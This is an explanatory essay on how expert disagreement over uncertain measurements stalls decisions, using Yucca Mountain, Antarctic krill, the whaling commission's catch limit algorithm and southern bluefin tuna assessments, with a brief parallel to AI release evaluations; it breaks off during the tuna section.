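# How disagreement over uncertain evaluation results stalls deployment decisions

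## How a dispute about a measurement becomes a stalled decision

The United States proposed to bury its high-level nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, where safety depends partly on how much water seeps through the rock. Sarewitz (2004) recounts in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that hydrologists in the early 1980s estimated the seepage at 4 to 10 millimetres a year, later studies lowered that to between 0.1 and 1, and a panel of seven outside experts then put it at 1 to 30. By 2002, after some twenty years of research, the range was wider than at the start, and the Department of Energy had only just received permission to apply for a licence to build.

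Many decisions about risky activities stall while experts dispute a measurement taken before the activity goes ahead. In fisheries, the measurement is an estimate of how many fish are left. In the oversight of artificial intelligence, it is a test of what a model can do, and the decision is whether to release the model.

An *evaluation* is a test or study that measures what a system can do or what state it is in. The evaluation for a fish stock is the *stock assessment*, in which scientists fit a model to catch and survey data to estimate the population's size and trend. A *threshold* is a level, fixed in advance, at which a stricter rule or safeguard applies. In the fishery for Antarctic krill, a small crustacean that penguins, seals and whales eat, the yearly catch limit of 620,000 tonnes is a threshold. According to Tiara Walters's *The krill crisis* (2026), the fleet reached the limit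 on 12 August 2026, and the fishery had to close more than three months before the season's end.

The *default outcome* is what happens if the decision-makers agree on nothing. Under a *consensus rule*, one member's objection can block a decision. An *advisory body* is a group of experts that reports on the evidence to the decision-makers, and its membership can affect the numbers. At Yucca Mountain, the Department of Energy had strong reasons to keep the project moving, and it sponsored the decade or more of research that produced the low estimates of seepage. Its scientists had little incentive to ask whether the true value was higher, though probably none of them consciously chose not to. With two outside bodies reviewing its science in a contentious setting, the department came under pressure to drill a tunnel and sample the rock directly.

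### Four disputes that pass for one

A dispute about "the science" may be about whether the data are sound, which model to use to interpret them, how much evidence is enough, or which error is worse. Further measurement helps resolve some of these disagreements much more than others.

Researchers disagreed about data from the tunnel at Yucca Mountain. Water in the rock 300 metres down appeared to contain radioactive isotopes from Cold War atmospheric weapons tests, which would mean it had come from the surface in less than 50 years. When researchers tried to reproduce the analysis, they got highly inconsistent results. Testing fresh samples and using a second laboratory is the right way to settle a dispute like this, though it does not always work at the first attempt.

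Even if the isotopes were really there, someone still had to convert them into a rate of flow, and they pointed to a rate perhaps ten times higher than the models had given. Measurement can decide between models when they make different predictions that someone can check, as the tunnel allowed. Fisheries scientists often lack such a test, because two models can fit the same past catches and differ only in what they predict for the future. *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) gives the example of the Peruvian anchoveta, whose catch fell from 10 million tonnes to near zero in a few years. Scientists studied the stock before and after the collapse, but they still did not agree on how much was due to fishing and how much to El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific.

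Deciding how much evidence is enough requires a standard. Douglas (2009), in *Science Wars and Policy Wars*, points out that hypothesis testing always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory, so someone has to decide how small a gap is acceptable. Sarewitz describes a dispute over oceanographers' plan to track ocean warming by timing sound waves across long distances, which biologists and environmentalists feared would harm whales. A National Research Council study could neither confirm nor exclude the harm. The oceanographers took the report as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their opposition. More measurement ends such a dispute only if the accumulated evidence satisfies the most demanding party. In AI oversight, the dispute is often over a *rule-out*, a finding that the evidence is strong enough to say a threshold has not been reached.

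Deciding which error is worse requires a value judgment. Studies of whale hearing could show how likely and how severe an injury would be, but not how many injured whales a better record of global warming was worth. That judgment also affects the standard of evidence, because people ask for more proof before risking the error they consider worse.

### When a disagreement changes the decision

Some invented numbers make the connection exact. Say that releasing a dangerous system costs 100, withholding a safe one costs 10, and a correct choice costs nothing. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected cost of releasing it is 100*p* and the expected cost of withholding it is 10(1 − *p*). Releasing is right only when

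100*p* < 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 10/110, or about 9%.

If one expert puts the danger at 5% and another at 30%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of that break-even point, so they disagree about whether to deploy. Estimates of 15% and 60% are further apart, but both are above the break-even point, so both experts would withhold.

| Probability of danger | Expected cost of releasing | Expected cost of withholding | Better choice | Most a perfect test is worth |
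|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | release | 5 |
| 15% | 15 | 8.5 | withhold | 8.5 |
| 17.5% | 17.5 | 8.25 | withhold | 8.25 |
| 30% | 30 | 7 | withhold | 7 |
| 60% | 60 | 4 | withhold | 4 |

The break-even probability depends only on the losses assigned to the two possible mistakes. Someone who assigns a loss of 50 to withholding a safe system will release it if they think the probability that it is unsafe is below 50/150, about 33%. At that threshold, the experts at 5% and 30% agree on releasing the system, while the pair at 15% and 60% disagree. Two people can therefore argue for a long time about a probability when they actually disagree about the losses.

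Decision-makers can use the same numbers to judge whether to wait for more evidence. Suppose they settle on a 17.5% chance that the system is dangerous, halfway between 5% and 30%. Withholding it then has an expected loss of 8.25 and releasing it an expected loss of 17.5, so without further evidence they should withhold it. A perfect test would reduce the expected loss to zero, because they could release every safe system and stop every dangerous one. Waiting for even a perfect test is therefore worthwhile only if the combined loss from testing and delay is less than 8.25.

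Real tests make mistakes. A test that flags 90% of dangerous systems and clears 90% of safe ones would cut the expected loss from 8.25 to about 2.6, a gain of about 5.7. If it still clears 90% of safe systems but flags only half of the dangerous ones, it is worth nothing. Even after a clean result, the probability of danger would be 10.5%, above the 9% threshold for withholding, so the decision-makers would withhold the system regardless of the result. Before paying for another study, it is worth asking which result would change the decision.

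Delaying a decision about a system that has not been deployed withholds the benefits of something that may well be safe. If the system is already in use, or the boats are already fishing, any harm builds up until the question is answered.

### The default outcome and the consensus rule

If the experts at 5% and 30% each have a veto, the outcome depends on the default. If the system is withheld until both agree to release it, the expert at 30% can keep it withheld by refusing. If it is released unless both agree to withhold it, the expert at 5% can ensure its release by refusing. The evidence is the same in both cases, and neither expert has persuaded the other. The default makes no difference for the pair at 15% and 60%, because both would withhold the system.

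A party that likes the default outcome can therefore get it by raising enough doubt to prevent agreement, without proving its own estimate right. Ludwig and colleagues give an example from the early history of the California sardine fishery. State scientists warned that the catch could not grow without limit and recommended an annual quota. The industry opposed the quota and found scientists willing to say that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. While the argument went unresolved, the industry could keep fishing without a quota, and the sardine population later collapsed. Ludwig and colleagues warn that calls for more research "may be mere delaying tactics", although the arithmetic above shows that they can also be sensible.

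Costanza (1993) argues in *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability* that most environmental regulations demand a certainty that science cannot supply, which lets interest groups exploit the uncertainty. He proposes that anyone who wants to use a resource deposit a bond large enough to cover the worst-case damage. They would get some of it back if the damage turned out smaller, which would give them a reason to reduce the uncertainty themselves. Somebody would still have to decide what the worst case is, and that could reopen the dispute at an earlier stage.

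A consensus rule strengthens whoever prefers the default, because they can block a change without persuading anyone else. If each of 25 members independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, a majority vote would almost always pass it, but a consensus rule would pass it only about 28% of the time. Real objections are not independent, but the example shows how little opposition is needed to block a proposal.

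The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), which manages Antarctic krill, decides by consensus. "If one disagrees, nothing is decided," its Italian commissioner told Mongabay in 2022. Its founders chose this rule because they wanted every country that might fish there to accept the common rules, according to Vos Actualités' *620 000 tonnes de krill pêchées, zéro nouvelle aire protégée en Antarctique* (2026). The rule has not prevented all progress. *Consensus decision-making in CCAMLR* records that badly depleted stocks of toothfish and mackerel icefish have recovered enough for controlled fishing in some areas.

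At the commission's October 2026 meeting, the default favoured different parties on different items. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports that China and Russia again blocked a protected area that Argentina and Chile had proposed near the Antarctic Peninsula, so those waters stay without that protection. Norway's request for larger krill catches also failed to get consensus, so the limit stays at 620,000 tonnes. Conflicts of interest could explain both refusals without any dispute over a measurement. But members have also accused one another of rejecting the evidence. In a 2022 statement carried by The Independent, the US State Department called Russia's "repeated rejection of the best available scientific information" an abuse of its commitment to consensus.

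### Whether more science ends the dispute

Ludwig and colleagues expected that scientists would never reach consensus about fisheries and other natural resources that people exploit. Nobody can run controlled, repeated experiments on an ocean. Natural variation hides overfishing until it is severe and often irreversible. Estimating the sustainable catch requires reducing fishing for a while, which costs the industry income with no guarantee of larger catches later. They also doubted that consensus would be enough. In 1899 E. W. Hilgard warned that irrigation would make California's soil salty, as it had in ancient Sumer some 3,000 years ago, but people irrigated anyway.

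Ludwig and colleagues therefore advised acting before scientists agree, and choosing actions that do tolerably well under several hypotheses, yield information, and can be reversed. In the arithmetic above, if decision-makers could recall a dangerous system early enough to cut the loss from 100 to 30, the break-even probability would rise from 9% to 25%. At a probability of 17.5%, the expected loss would then be 5.25 from releasing and 8.25 from withholding, so releasing would become the better choice. The loss can't be reduced this way when a fishery collapses beyond recovery, which is why, for Ludwig and colleagues, acting early nearly always means imposing restrictions.

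Rosenberg, Fogarty and colleagues (1993), in *Achieving Sustainable Use of Renewable Resources*, replied that this history was too bleak. They argued that fisheries management has also had successes, and that overexploitation is neither inevitable nor generally the result of inadequate scientific advice. They blamed open access to the fishing grounds and managers who took risks when the evidence was uncertain. If they are right, the advice was often good enough to act on, and more research would not have fixed the main problem. Socolow (1993), in *Achieving Sustainable Development That Is Mindful of Human Imperfection*, asked Ludwig and colleagues whether sustainable fishing is impossible because of how fish populations behave or because of how people behave. He took their answer to be people. As an outsider to the field, he was surprised by their low opinion of ecology, because he thought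 population biology must have helped to restrict whaling.

Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, also doubts that research brings agreement, but he sees more facts than anyone can combine, where Ludwig and colleagues see too little evidence of the right kind. Each side can choose legitimate facts that support the position it already held, a condition he calls an "excess of objectivity". Scientific disciplines also differ in what they value. When two researchers reported in 2001 that genes from engineered maize had spread into native Mexican varieties, their harshest critics engineered individual crops, while their defenders studied ecosystems.

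Sarewitz concludes that controversy often produces uncertainty, and that uncertainty grows as higher stakes bring in more institutions and disciplines. In 1985 seismologists estimated a 95% chance of a mid-size earthquake by 1993 on the Parkfield segment of California's San Andreas fault, which runs through thinly populated farmland. The profession endorsed the figure, but the earthquake still had not happened by the end of 2003. Sarewitz thinks the experts would have been less certain and less united if the prediction had been for San Francisco. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody made such a prediction for San Francisco.

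Sarewitz contrasts this with the dispute over Florida's vote count in the 2000 US presidential election, which science did not settle. The certified margin was 537 votes, and election officials had excluded more than 175,000 ballots that seemed to show no vote or too many. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days without any agreement on the true count, and the public broadly accepted the new president. Sarewitz wants environmental disputes to be resolved the same way, with the conflict over values argued out first. He suggests a "quiet period" during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in public deliberation must also state the values and interests behind it. Politicians who preferred to do nothing could then no longer say that they were waiting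 for the next study. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a commission that decides by consensus may have no equivalent of the court that could impose an answer in Florida.

Yucca Mountain only partly supports Sarewitz's argument. The project moved forward in 2002 because a party sympathetic to the nuclear industry had consolidated its power, while uncertainty about the site was still growing. But the direct samples were useful because they cast serious doubt on the low estimate that had let the department conclude that the site met safety standards, and a wide range that contains the true value is better than a narrow one that misses it. *In Defense of Evidence-Based Policy-Making*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar complaint about a later Sarewitz essay that touched on COVID-19, objecting that he seems to reject the idea of better and worse levels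 of knowledge.

Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, found an inconsistency in Sarewitz's remedy. Sarewitz had argued that facts and values are mixed together, but he proposed holding the science back while politicians dealt with the values, which separates them again. Lövbrand and Öberg wanted scientists and the people who use their results to discuss openly how provisional scientific advice is. Sarewitz and Pielke (2005), in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, replied mostly on practical grounds that natural scientists have neither the time nor the incentive for that discussion, and that a shared philosophy of knowledge does not get opponents to act. They argued that opponents act when one of them gains enough power to force its agenda on the other, or when somebody finds an option that both prefer to continuing the conflict. Fisheries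 scientists have tried to supply such an option with the *management procedure*, a formula that the parties agree on in advance and that turns specified data into a catch limit.

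## The whaling commission: from disputed estimates to a formula

Whale scientists wrote one of the first management procedures, but the commission they wrote it for has never used it to set a commercial quota. Governments founded the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in 1946 to regulate whaling and conserve whale stocks. Member governments nominate most of the scientists on its advisory body, the Scientific Committee. Catch limits are set in the Schedule, an annex to the whaling convention that is binding on members. Changing the Schedule takes three quarters of the votes cast, so just over a quarter can block a change.

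### Stocks in three classes

An unhunted whale population eventually stops growing because deaths balance births. When hunting shrinks it, births outnumber natural deaths, and whalers can take the yearly surplus without reducing the population further. The largest surplus, called the maximum sustainable yield, occurs at an intermediate population size, which whale biologists have usually put at about 60% of the unhunted number.

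The Commission adopted a "new management procedure" in 1975, according to a history by its long-serving secretary, Ray Gambell. Scientists compared the size of each stock with the population size that gives the maximum yield, and this comparison determined which of three classes the stock belonged to.

| Class | Stock size, compared with the size that gives the maximum yield | Catch limit |
|---|---|---|
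| Initial Management Stock | more than 20% above | up to 90% of the maximum yield |
| Sustained Management Stock | from 10% below to 20% above | up to 90% of the maximum yield, less a tenth of that for each 1% the stock is below |
| Protection Stock | more than 10% below | zero |

Suppose a stock gives its maximum yield of 1,000 whales a year when it numbers 60,000. If scientists estimate the stock at 60,000, the catch limit is 900. At 57,000 it is 450, and at 54,000 it is zero. Two scientists whose estimates differ by a tenth could therefore recommend a catch of 900 whales or none, and whale counts are seldom that accurate because whales spend most of their lives underwater.

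The scientists also needed to know the maximum yield, which depends on how fast whales breed. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) still used both 1% and 4% of the stock a year as reference values. The same population estimate could therefore support catch limits that differed by a factor of four.

For 1977, the International Whaling Commission provisionally listed several stocks, including fin whales off northern Norway and minke whales off West Greenland, as Sustained Management Stocks until it had enough information to classify them. Whalers could keep hunting stocks in this class, so the lack of data benefited the industry.

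When members of the Scientific Committee disagreed, it reported their competing views, and government delegates had to choose between them or bargain over a number. Some delegates bargained even when the Committee gave a single figure. According to a report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, the Commission followed the Committee's advice in 1983 and cut Norway's minke quota from 1,690 to 635, although European nations pushed for 885. Norway later objected when the Commission classified the north-eastern Atlantic minke whales as a Protection Stock. The Dutch treaty series, the Tractatenblad, records that the classification came into force on 30 January 1986 but did not bind Norway.

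### The 1982 vote

Member states proposed a moratorium on commercial whaling 29 times between 1972 and 1982, although the Scientific Committee had agreed early in that period that science could not justify a blanket ban. On 23 July 1982, in Brighton, the Commission voted for one by 25 to 7, with five abstentions. Because abstentions do not count, the ban received one more vote than it needed. Reuters (1982) reported that many delegates cheered. According to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*, eight members still had whaling industries. Of these, Japan, the Soviet Union, Norway, Iceland, South Korea, Peru and Brazil voted against the ban, and only Spain did not.

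The new paragraph 10(e) of the Schedule set every commercial catch limit to zero from the 1985/86 season on the high seas and the 1986 season in coastal waters. *Catch limits for western North Pacific sei, Bryde's and common minke whales*, by Japan's RMP Team, reproduces the text. The Commission promised to keep the zero limits under review "based upon the best scientific advice", to assess their effects on the stocks by 1990, and to consider setting other limits.

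*The 'moratorium'*, a page by the International Whaling Commission's secretariat, lists two disagreements among the reasons for the vote. Members had struggled to agree on catch limits because the information that the 1975 procedure required was so uncertain, and they differed on whether whaling was acceptable. Hammond and Donovan (2024), in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission*, likewise describe scientific uncertainty as one reason for the pause. A government that voted for the ban because nobody could calculate a safe catch would have reason to change its vote once somebody could, but a government that thought whaling wrong would not. The 25 to 7 count does not show how many governments voted for the ban for each reason.

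After the vote, the limit for any disputed stock was zero by default, and raising it would take three quarters of the votes. But the convention exempts a member from a Schedule change if it objects in time, and Norway, the Soviet Union, Japan and Peru did so. Peru withdrew its objection in 1983, and in return the Commission let it keep its quota of Bryde's whales for another year, with a slight reduction the year after. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) describes what other whaling states did. Japan later withdrew its objection and hunted whales under the convention's exemption for scientific research. Iceland had not objected, but it left the Commission in 1992, rejoined in 2002 with a retroactive objection, and resumed whaling in 2006. Norway still hunts under its objection.

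### The Revised Management Procedure

The Scientific Committee spent over eight years on a replacement for the 1975 classes. It recognised that its data were limited and would probably remain so. The Committee worked to three objectives: stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of depleting a stock below a chosen level, and the highest continuing yield. These objectives conflict because a larger catch usually means a greater risk of depletion.

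The result was the Revised Management Procedure, whose central formula is the catch limit algorithm. The Commission published the specification as Annex H to its 44th report. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) restates it in the same notation and gives the usual values of its constants.

The inputs are the number of whales caught in each year since hunting began and every estimate of abundance from sighting surveys, together with the statistical error of those estimates. Nobody has to estimate the maximum yield beforehand. A simple population model connects the catches to the surveys:

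*P*ₜ₊₁ = *P*ₜ − *C*ₜ + 1.4184 × *μ* × *P*ₜ × (1 − (*P*ₜ/*P*₀)²)

Here *P*ₜ is the number of whales at the start of year *t*, *C*ₜ is that year's catch, *P*₀ is the number before hunting began, and *μ* is the stock's productivity. Next year's population is this year's, minus the catch, plus natural growth. Growth falls to zero as the population approaches *P*₀.

Two unknowns, *μ* and the ratio *D* of the present population to *P*₀, determine the whole history of the stock. The calculation starts by treating every value of *μ* from 0 to 0.05 and every value of *D* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It also allows for biased surveys, which may have counted up to two thirds too many whales. It then raises the probability of combinations that fit the survey estimates and lowers the probability of the rest. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, except that the designers multiplied the variances of the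 survey estimates by 16, which makes their standard errors four times as large. The calculation therefore treats a 20% error as 80%, so one unusual survey cannot move the limit very far.

For each combination of values, the formula gives the catch *L* that the rule would allow if those values were known to be true:

*L* = 0 if *D* is 0.54 or less

*L* = 3 × *μ* × (*D* − 0.54) × *P* if *D* is above 0.54

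A stock of 20,000 whales at 70% of its unexploited size, with a productivity of 0.02, would have a permitted catch of 3 × 0.02 × 0.16 × 20,000, or 192 whales. In the population model, this stock would grow by about 289 whales a year without hunting, so it would still grow by about 97 with the catch. As the stock grows, the permitted catch rises and the natural growth shrinks, until the two are equal at about 75% of the unexploited size. Productivity multiplies both the catch and the growth, so it cancels out, and fast-breeding and slow-breeding stocks would settle at the same fraction. Scientists who disagree about productivity can therefore agree on a rule that protects the stock under either view, although they would still expect different catches.

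Nobody knows the true values, so the calculation produces a range of possible catches with a probability for each. The limit is the catch at a chosen percentile of that range, typically the 41st. At that percentile, there is a 41% chance that the ideal catch is lower than the limit. In the table, the population is still 20,000 whales and the productivity is still 0.02, but *D* is uncertain.

| Possible values of *D*, all equally likely | 41st percentile of *D* | Catch limit |
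|---|---|---|
| exactly 0.70 | 0.70 | 192 |
| 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.68 | 170 |
| 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.65 | 127 |
| 0 to 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |

The middle of the range is 0.70 in each of the first three rows, and the limit falls only because the range widens. The last row shows the starting range, before any survey. At that point there is a 54% chance that the stock is at or below the cut-off, so the limit is zero until surveys provide evidence for a higher one. This gives a whaling country a reason to pay for good surveys, much like the incentive Costanza wanted his bond to create.

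In 2019 Japan's RMP Team ran the calculation for three whale stocks in the western North Pacific. An estimate of 34,718 sei whales gave a catch limit of 174, or 0.5% of the stock. The limit was 187 for Bryde's whales, from an estimate of 34,473, and 180 for minke whales, from an estimate of 20,513.

### Testing the formula on simulated whales

Ludwig and colleagues complained that nobody can run repeated experiments on an ocean. The Scientific Committee used computer simulations instead, testing several scientists' proposed procedures on the same simulated populations. In 1991 it chose Justin Cooke's procedure.

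A trial begins with a model stock that has more detail than the formula's own model, including the whales' ages and sexes. Only the programmers know its true size. After 30 years of past catches, the program produces a survey estimate with random error, and the procedure turns the data into a catch limit. The program removes that many whales, lets the rest breed for a year, and repeats the cycle, usually with a new survey every five years. Because the survey errors are random, the programmers run each trial at least a hundred times. The early trials covered 100 years of whaling.

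Aldrin and colleagues reran most of the important trials for 300 years. In some the stock started almost untouched, and in others at 60%, 30% or only 5% of its natural ceiling, the carrying capacity. They set productivity at 1% or 4%. They also built in errors that the formula had no way of detecting:

- surveys that counted 50% too many whales, or 50% too few
- catch records that showed only half of the whales killed
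- disasters that halved the population, on average every fifty years
- a carrying capacity that doubled or halved over a century
- surveys every ten years instead of every five

The performance measures correspond to the three objectives. For conservation, the team recorded the stock's final size and the lowest size it reached. For the industry, they recorded the average catch and how much it changed from year to year.

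The programmers also use one trial, with a nearly untouched stock and a productivity of 1%, for tuning. They adjust the percentile until the median run ends at a target, traditionally 60%, 66% or 72% of carrying capacity after 100 years. Tuning rival procedures to the same target makes the comparison fair, because none can look better simply by catching fewer whales. Choosing the target means deciding how much catch to give up for a larger stock, which is the value judgment about errors that survey data can't settle. The target expresses that judgment as a single number, which delegates can debate separately from the whale counts.

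That choice mattered less in the long run than it appeared to. Aldrin and colleagues found that the stocks were still recovering after 100 years. By year 300, the versions tuned to 60%, 66% and 72% had medians of 73%, 74% and 76%, close to the 75% at which the formula would settle with perfect knowledge. The long-run median stayed at or above 70% even with a much higher percentile, so the team had to change the constant 3 in the formula to allow larger catches. They worked in Norway, which uses the algorithm to manage its minke hunt and would gain from a lower target. However, they included trials with a productivity of 0.6%, which they considered implausibly low.

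The National Marine Fisheries Service's *Whaling* (1994) announced an independent peer review of the algorithm, arranged by the United States. The Scientific Committee later agreed that it had adequately addressed the concerns arising from the review.

Simulations can test a formula only against problems their designers anticipated. For whales, the hardest problem is determining where one stock ends and the next begins, because a limit that is safe for a single large stock could wipe out a small one in the same waters. The Committee therefore runs extra trials for each region, but scientists still disagree about which hypotheses to include. Japan's RMP Team used only hypotheses that the data reasonably supported and considered some of the others closer to speculation.

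The choice of area also matters. In the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Report of a Panel Appointed to Review Research and Recommendations* (2024), reviewers accepted limits of 154 Bryde's whales and 56 sei whales (down from 174 sei whales in 2019). They pointed out that these limits are based on the assumption that whales mix fully across areas extending beyond Japanese waters, although Japan takes its whole catch within its own waters. Even so, the argument had narrowed to assumptions that the scientists could write down and test. Other fisheries bodies, including the one for southern bluefin tuna, took up the method.

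### Accepted but not used

In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), members accepted that the specification completed the main scientific part of the work. But they agreed not to use it until the Schedule contained a full Revised Management Scheme, with inspectors and observers, survey standards, and a way to keep total catches within the limits. The 1975 classes remained the legal basis for classifying stocks, according to the International Whaling Commission (1998), although members had recognised in 1992 that the classes were deficient.

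There was good reason to want inspectors, since the same resolution records that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. The algorithm treats the catch record as exact. The trials with half the catches missing tested how well it worked despite past cheating, but a limit can't protect whales if whalers secretly exceed it. In 1998 the International Whaling Commission also agreed that a limit would be the total number of whales people could remove, after members had proposed counting those killed by ships and fishing nets.

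Delegates negotiated over inspection for more than a decade. At a 2001 meeting in Monaco they still had to settle how many international observers to require, how to track the ships, how quickly to report each kill, whether to keep a DNA register of dead whales, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package that would put observers or inspectors on all boats where practical, check meat in the markets against DNA registers, and initially, for perhaps five years, confine whaling to national waters. The package would also end the moratorium on a fixed date.

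Some governments considered the package a good basis for further work. Others found its provisions on animal welfare, compliance and scientific whaling inadequate, and some objected to linking the new scheme with the end of the moratorium. A year later, members still disagreed about whether there should be any link. A government that opposed any link would not have accepted even an excellent inspection scheme as grounds for reopening whaling. Japan put its own version to a vote in 2005 and lost by 23 to 29, with five abstentions. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse, and the Commission planned no further formal talks for the next year.

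Whaling states had reason to feel misled. They were told in 1982 that better science might allow other catch limits, and by 1994 the Commission had accepted a method for calculating them. The convention provides for the use of whales as well as their conservation, and it requires changes to the Schedule to be based on scientific findings. *The "Whale War" Between Japan and U.S.*, a law article on the Japanese case, cites the Scientific Committee's view that the minke whale, by then the only commercial target in the Antarctic, was far from extinction.

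Their opponents never agreed that a safe catch limit would be enough. In Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, the British government calls commercial whaling unnecessarily cruel, an objection that applies however many whales there are. An FAO paper from the period of the inspection talks reports that whale-watching had become an industry not entirely compatible with whaling, and that some people thought whales, if they belonged to anyone, belonged to humanity. The formula doesn't address these arguments because its designers assumed that people would hunt whales and asked only how many they could safely kill.

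The voting rule turned this disagreement into a stalemate. Herro reports in *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* that in June 2006 members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the ban "no longer necessary". Lifting the ban would have required 49 of those 65 votes. A compromise proposed in 2010 would have let members hunt for ten years under the Commission's control in exchange for smaller catches. In its proposal, the International Whaling Commission (2010) identifies catch limits and international trade as the hardest issues. One difficulty was how to handle stocks for which no established procedure had yet produced advice. Members could not agree on the compromise.

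### Whaling outside the Commission

In September 2018 the Commission voted down a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling. That December Japan announced that it would leave, and in July 2019 it began commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan calculates its catch limits with the Commission's algorithm, as Norway does, and both tune it to 60%, the least cautious of the traditional targets. The Fisheries Agency of Japan has since used it for fin whales too. National governments therefore use the Commission's procedure to set commercial quotas, but they choose the target and approve the result themselves, without the international inspection that members spent a decade trying to design.

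The Commission met in Hobart, Australia, in September and October 2026, forty years after the moratorium took effect. Kessler (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a draft resolution to reopen the way to commercial whaling, with Palau and St. Kitts and Nevis among the co-sponsors. It was withdrawn on the last day. The campaign group OceanCare had lobbied against such a move. Its *NGOs appellieren an Tropenparadies Antigua und Barbuda* reports that when Antigua and Barbuda's commissioner was asked in 2024 about a possible bargain with Japan, he pointed to more than $200 million in Japanese support over two decades and asked whether that was wrong.

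Opponents of whaling also failed to get the three quarters of the votes they needed for a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*, the proposal, which Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay first made in the late 1990s, fell four votes short. Norway repeated that people must in principle be able to use whales.

Iceland may stop whaling without any decision by the Commission. Its whalers did not hunt in 2024 or 2025, partly because demand was weak. Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026) reports that they went out again in June 2026, after the country's marine research institute had recommended lower limits of 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales. The Icelandic government now says it will introduce a bill next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters.

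## Southern bluefin tuna: a quota frozen by rival assessments

The governments that fish for southern bluefin tuna adopted a management procedure in 2011 and then used it to set commercial catch limits, which the whaling commission never managed to do. More than twenty years had passed since their scientists first disagreed about whether the stock would recover. In that time, Japan fished beyond its quota in the name of research, and Australia and New Zealand took it to court.

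Southern bluefin tuna can live for 40 years and start breeding at 8 to 12. Their only known spawning ground lies between Java and Australia. Japanese crews catch them on the high seas with longlines, which carry thousands of baited hooks, while Australian crews net juveniles closer to shore and fatten most of them in cages. Annual catches peaked at up to 80,000 tonnes, according to *Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna*, from Australia's Department of Agriculture. A stock that breeds so late recovers slowly, so years can pass before anyone knows whether a catch limit is low enough.

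Australia, Japan and New Zealand agreed their first joint limit in 1985, at 38,650 tonnes, according to Serdy's *The Other Australia/Japan Dispute on Living Marine Resources*. Three years later, scientists from all three countries advised that the only safe catch was zero, and that governments unwilling to go that far should at least halve the quotas. The governments cut the limit to 15,500 tonnes and then, in 1989, to 11,750: 6,065 for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. In 1990 they agreed to carry this limit over each year unless there was clear scientific evidence of recovery or of a need for further cuts. They also recorded that they did not want to be locked into an inappropriate limit. Each country's allocation in 2003 was the same as in 1989.

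The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) took over in 1994. It can set a catch limit only by a unanimous vote of the members present, so any of the three founders could block a change. Serdy was on Australia's legal team in the later litigation and takes much of his account of the science from Tom Polacheck, one of Australia's scientists. The criticisms of Japan below therefore come mostly from Japan's opponents in the case.

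### Estimating fish where nobody fishes

The two sides largely agreed on how badly depleted the stock was but disagreed about its future. At the time of the litigation, Australian scientists estimated the breeding stock at 7% to 15% of its 1960 level, and Japanese scientists at 12% of its 1951 level. In 1989 both teams had projected what would happen if the quotas stayed the same. Every Japanese projection showed the breeding stock growing. The Australian projections showed it growing if recruitment, the number of young fish joining the stock each year, returned to its average, and shrinking if recruitment stayed at its recent low. Japan's scientists called the Australian projections deliberately pessimistic, and the Australians replied that the Japanese projections depended on optimistic assumptions.

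The forecast mattered more once the commission adopted a target of rebuilding the breeding stock to its 1980 level by 2020. A government that expected the stock to reach the target easily could ask for a larger catch straight away. Japan repeatedly asked for one, and Australia and New Zealand refused.

Much of the argument was about catch rates. Scientists measure how many tuna a fleet catches for a given number of hooks, called catch per unit effort, and treat a rising rate as a sign of a growing stock. For southern bluefin, they divided the ocean into squares of five degrees of latitude and longitude and relied heavily on the logbooks of Japanese longliners. But by 1993 the Japanese fleet was fishing in far fewer squares and months than before, so scientists had no catch rates for the rest.

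Japan argued that this was happening because the stock was probably recovering, so crews could fill their quotas in smaller areas and shorter seasons, according to a 2001 commentary in The Japan Times. But the scientists had also noticed boats moving away from areas that used to yield large, valuable fish, which could mean that those areas no longer held many. If Japan was right, the frozen quota was itself reducing the data. Boats with small quotas visited fewer squares, and the missing squares made it harder to agree on whether to raise the quota.

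The scientists set two bounds on how many fish might be in the squares with no boats. The *constant squares* hypothesis assumes the same density of fish there as in the squares being fished, as if captains chose their squares at random. The *variable squares* hypothesis assumes there are no fish there, as if captains knew exactly where the fish were. An invented ocean of ten squares shows how far apart the two bounds are. In each case the index is the catch rate multiplied by the number of squares assumed to hold fish.

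| | Squares with boats | Fish per thousand hooks there | Index, constant squares | Index, variable squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Later year | 4 | 8 | 80 | 32 |

The same logbooks show a 60% increase under one hypothesis and a 36% decline under the other. Scientists can combine the two by weighting them. With equal weights, the later index is 56, a rise of 12%. If constant squares gets only a quarter of the weight, the index is 44, a fall of 12%. In practice, they gave the most weight to a method between the two extremes, which estimates the density in an empty square from nearby squares and months.

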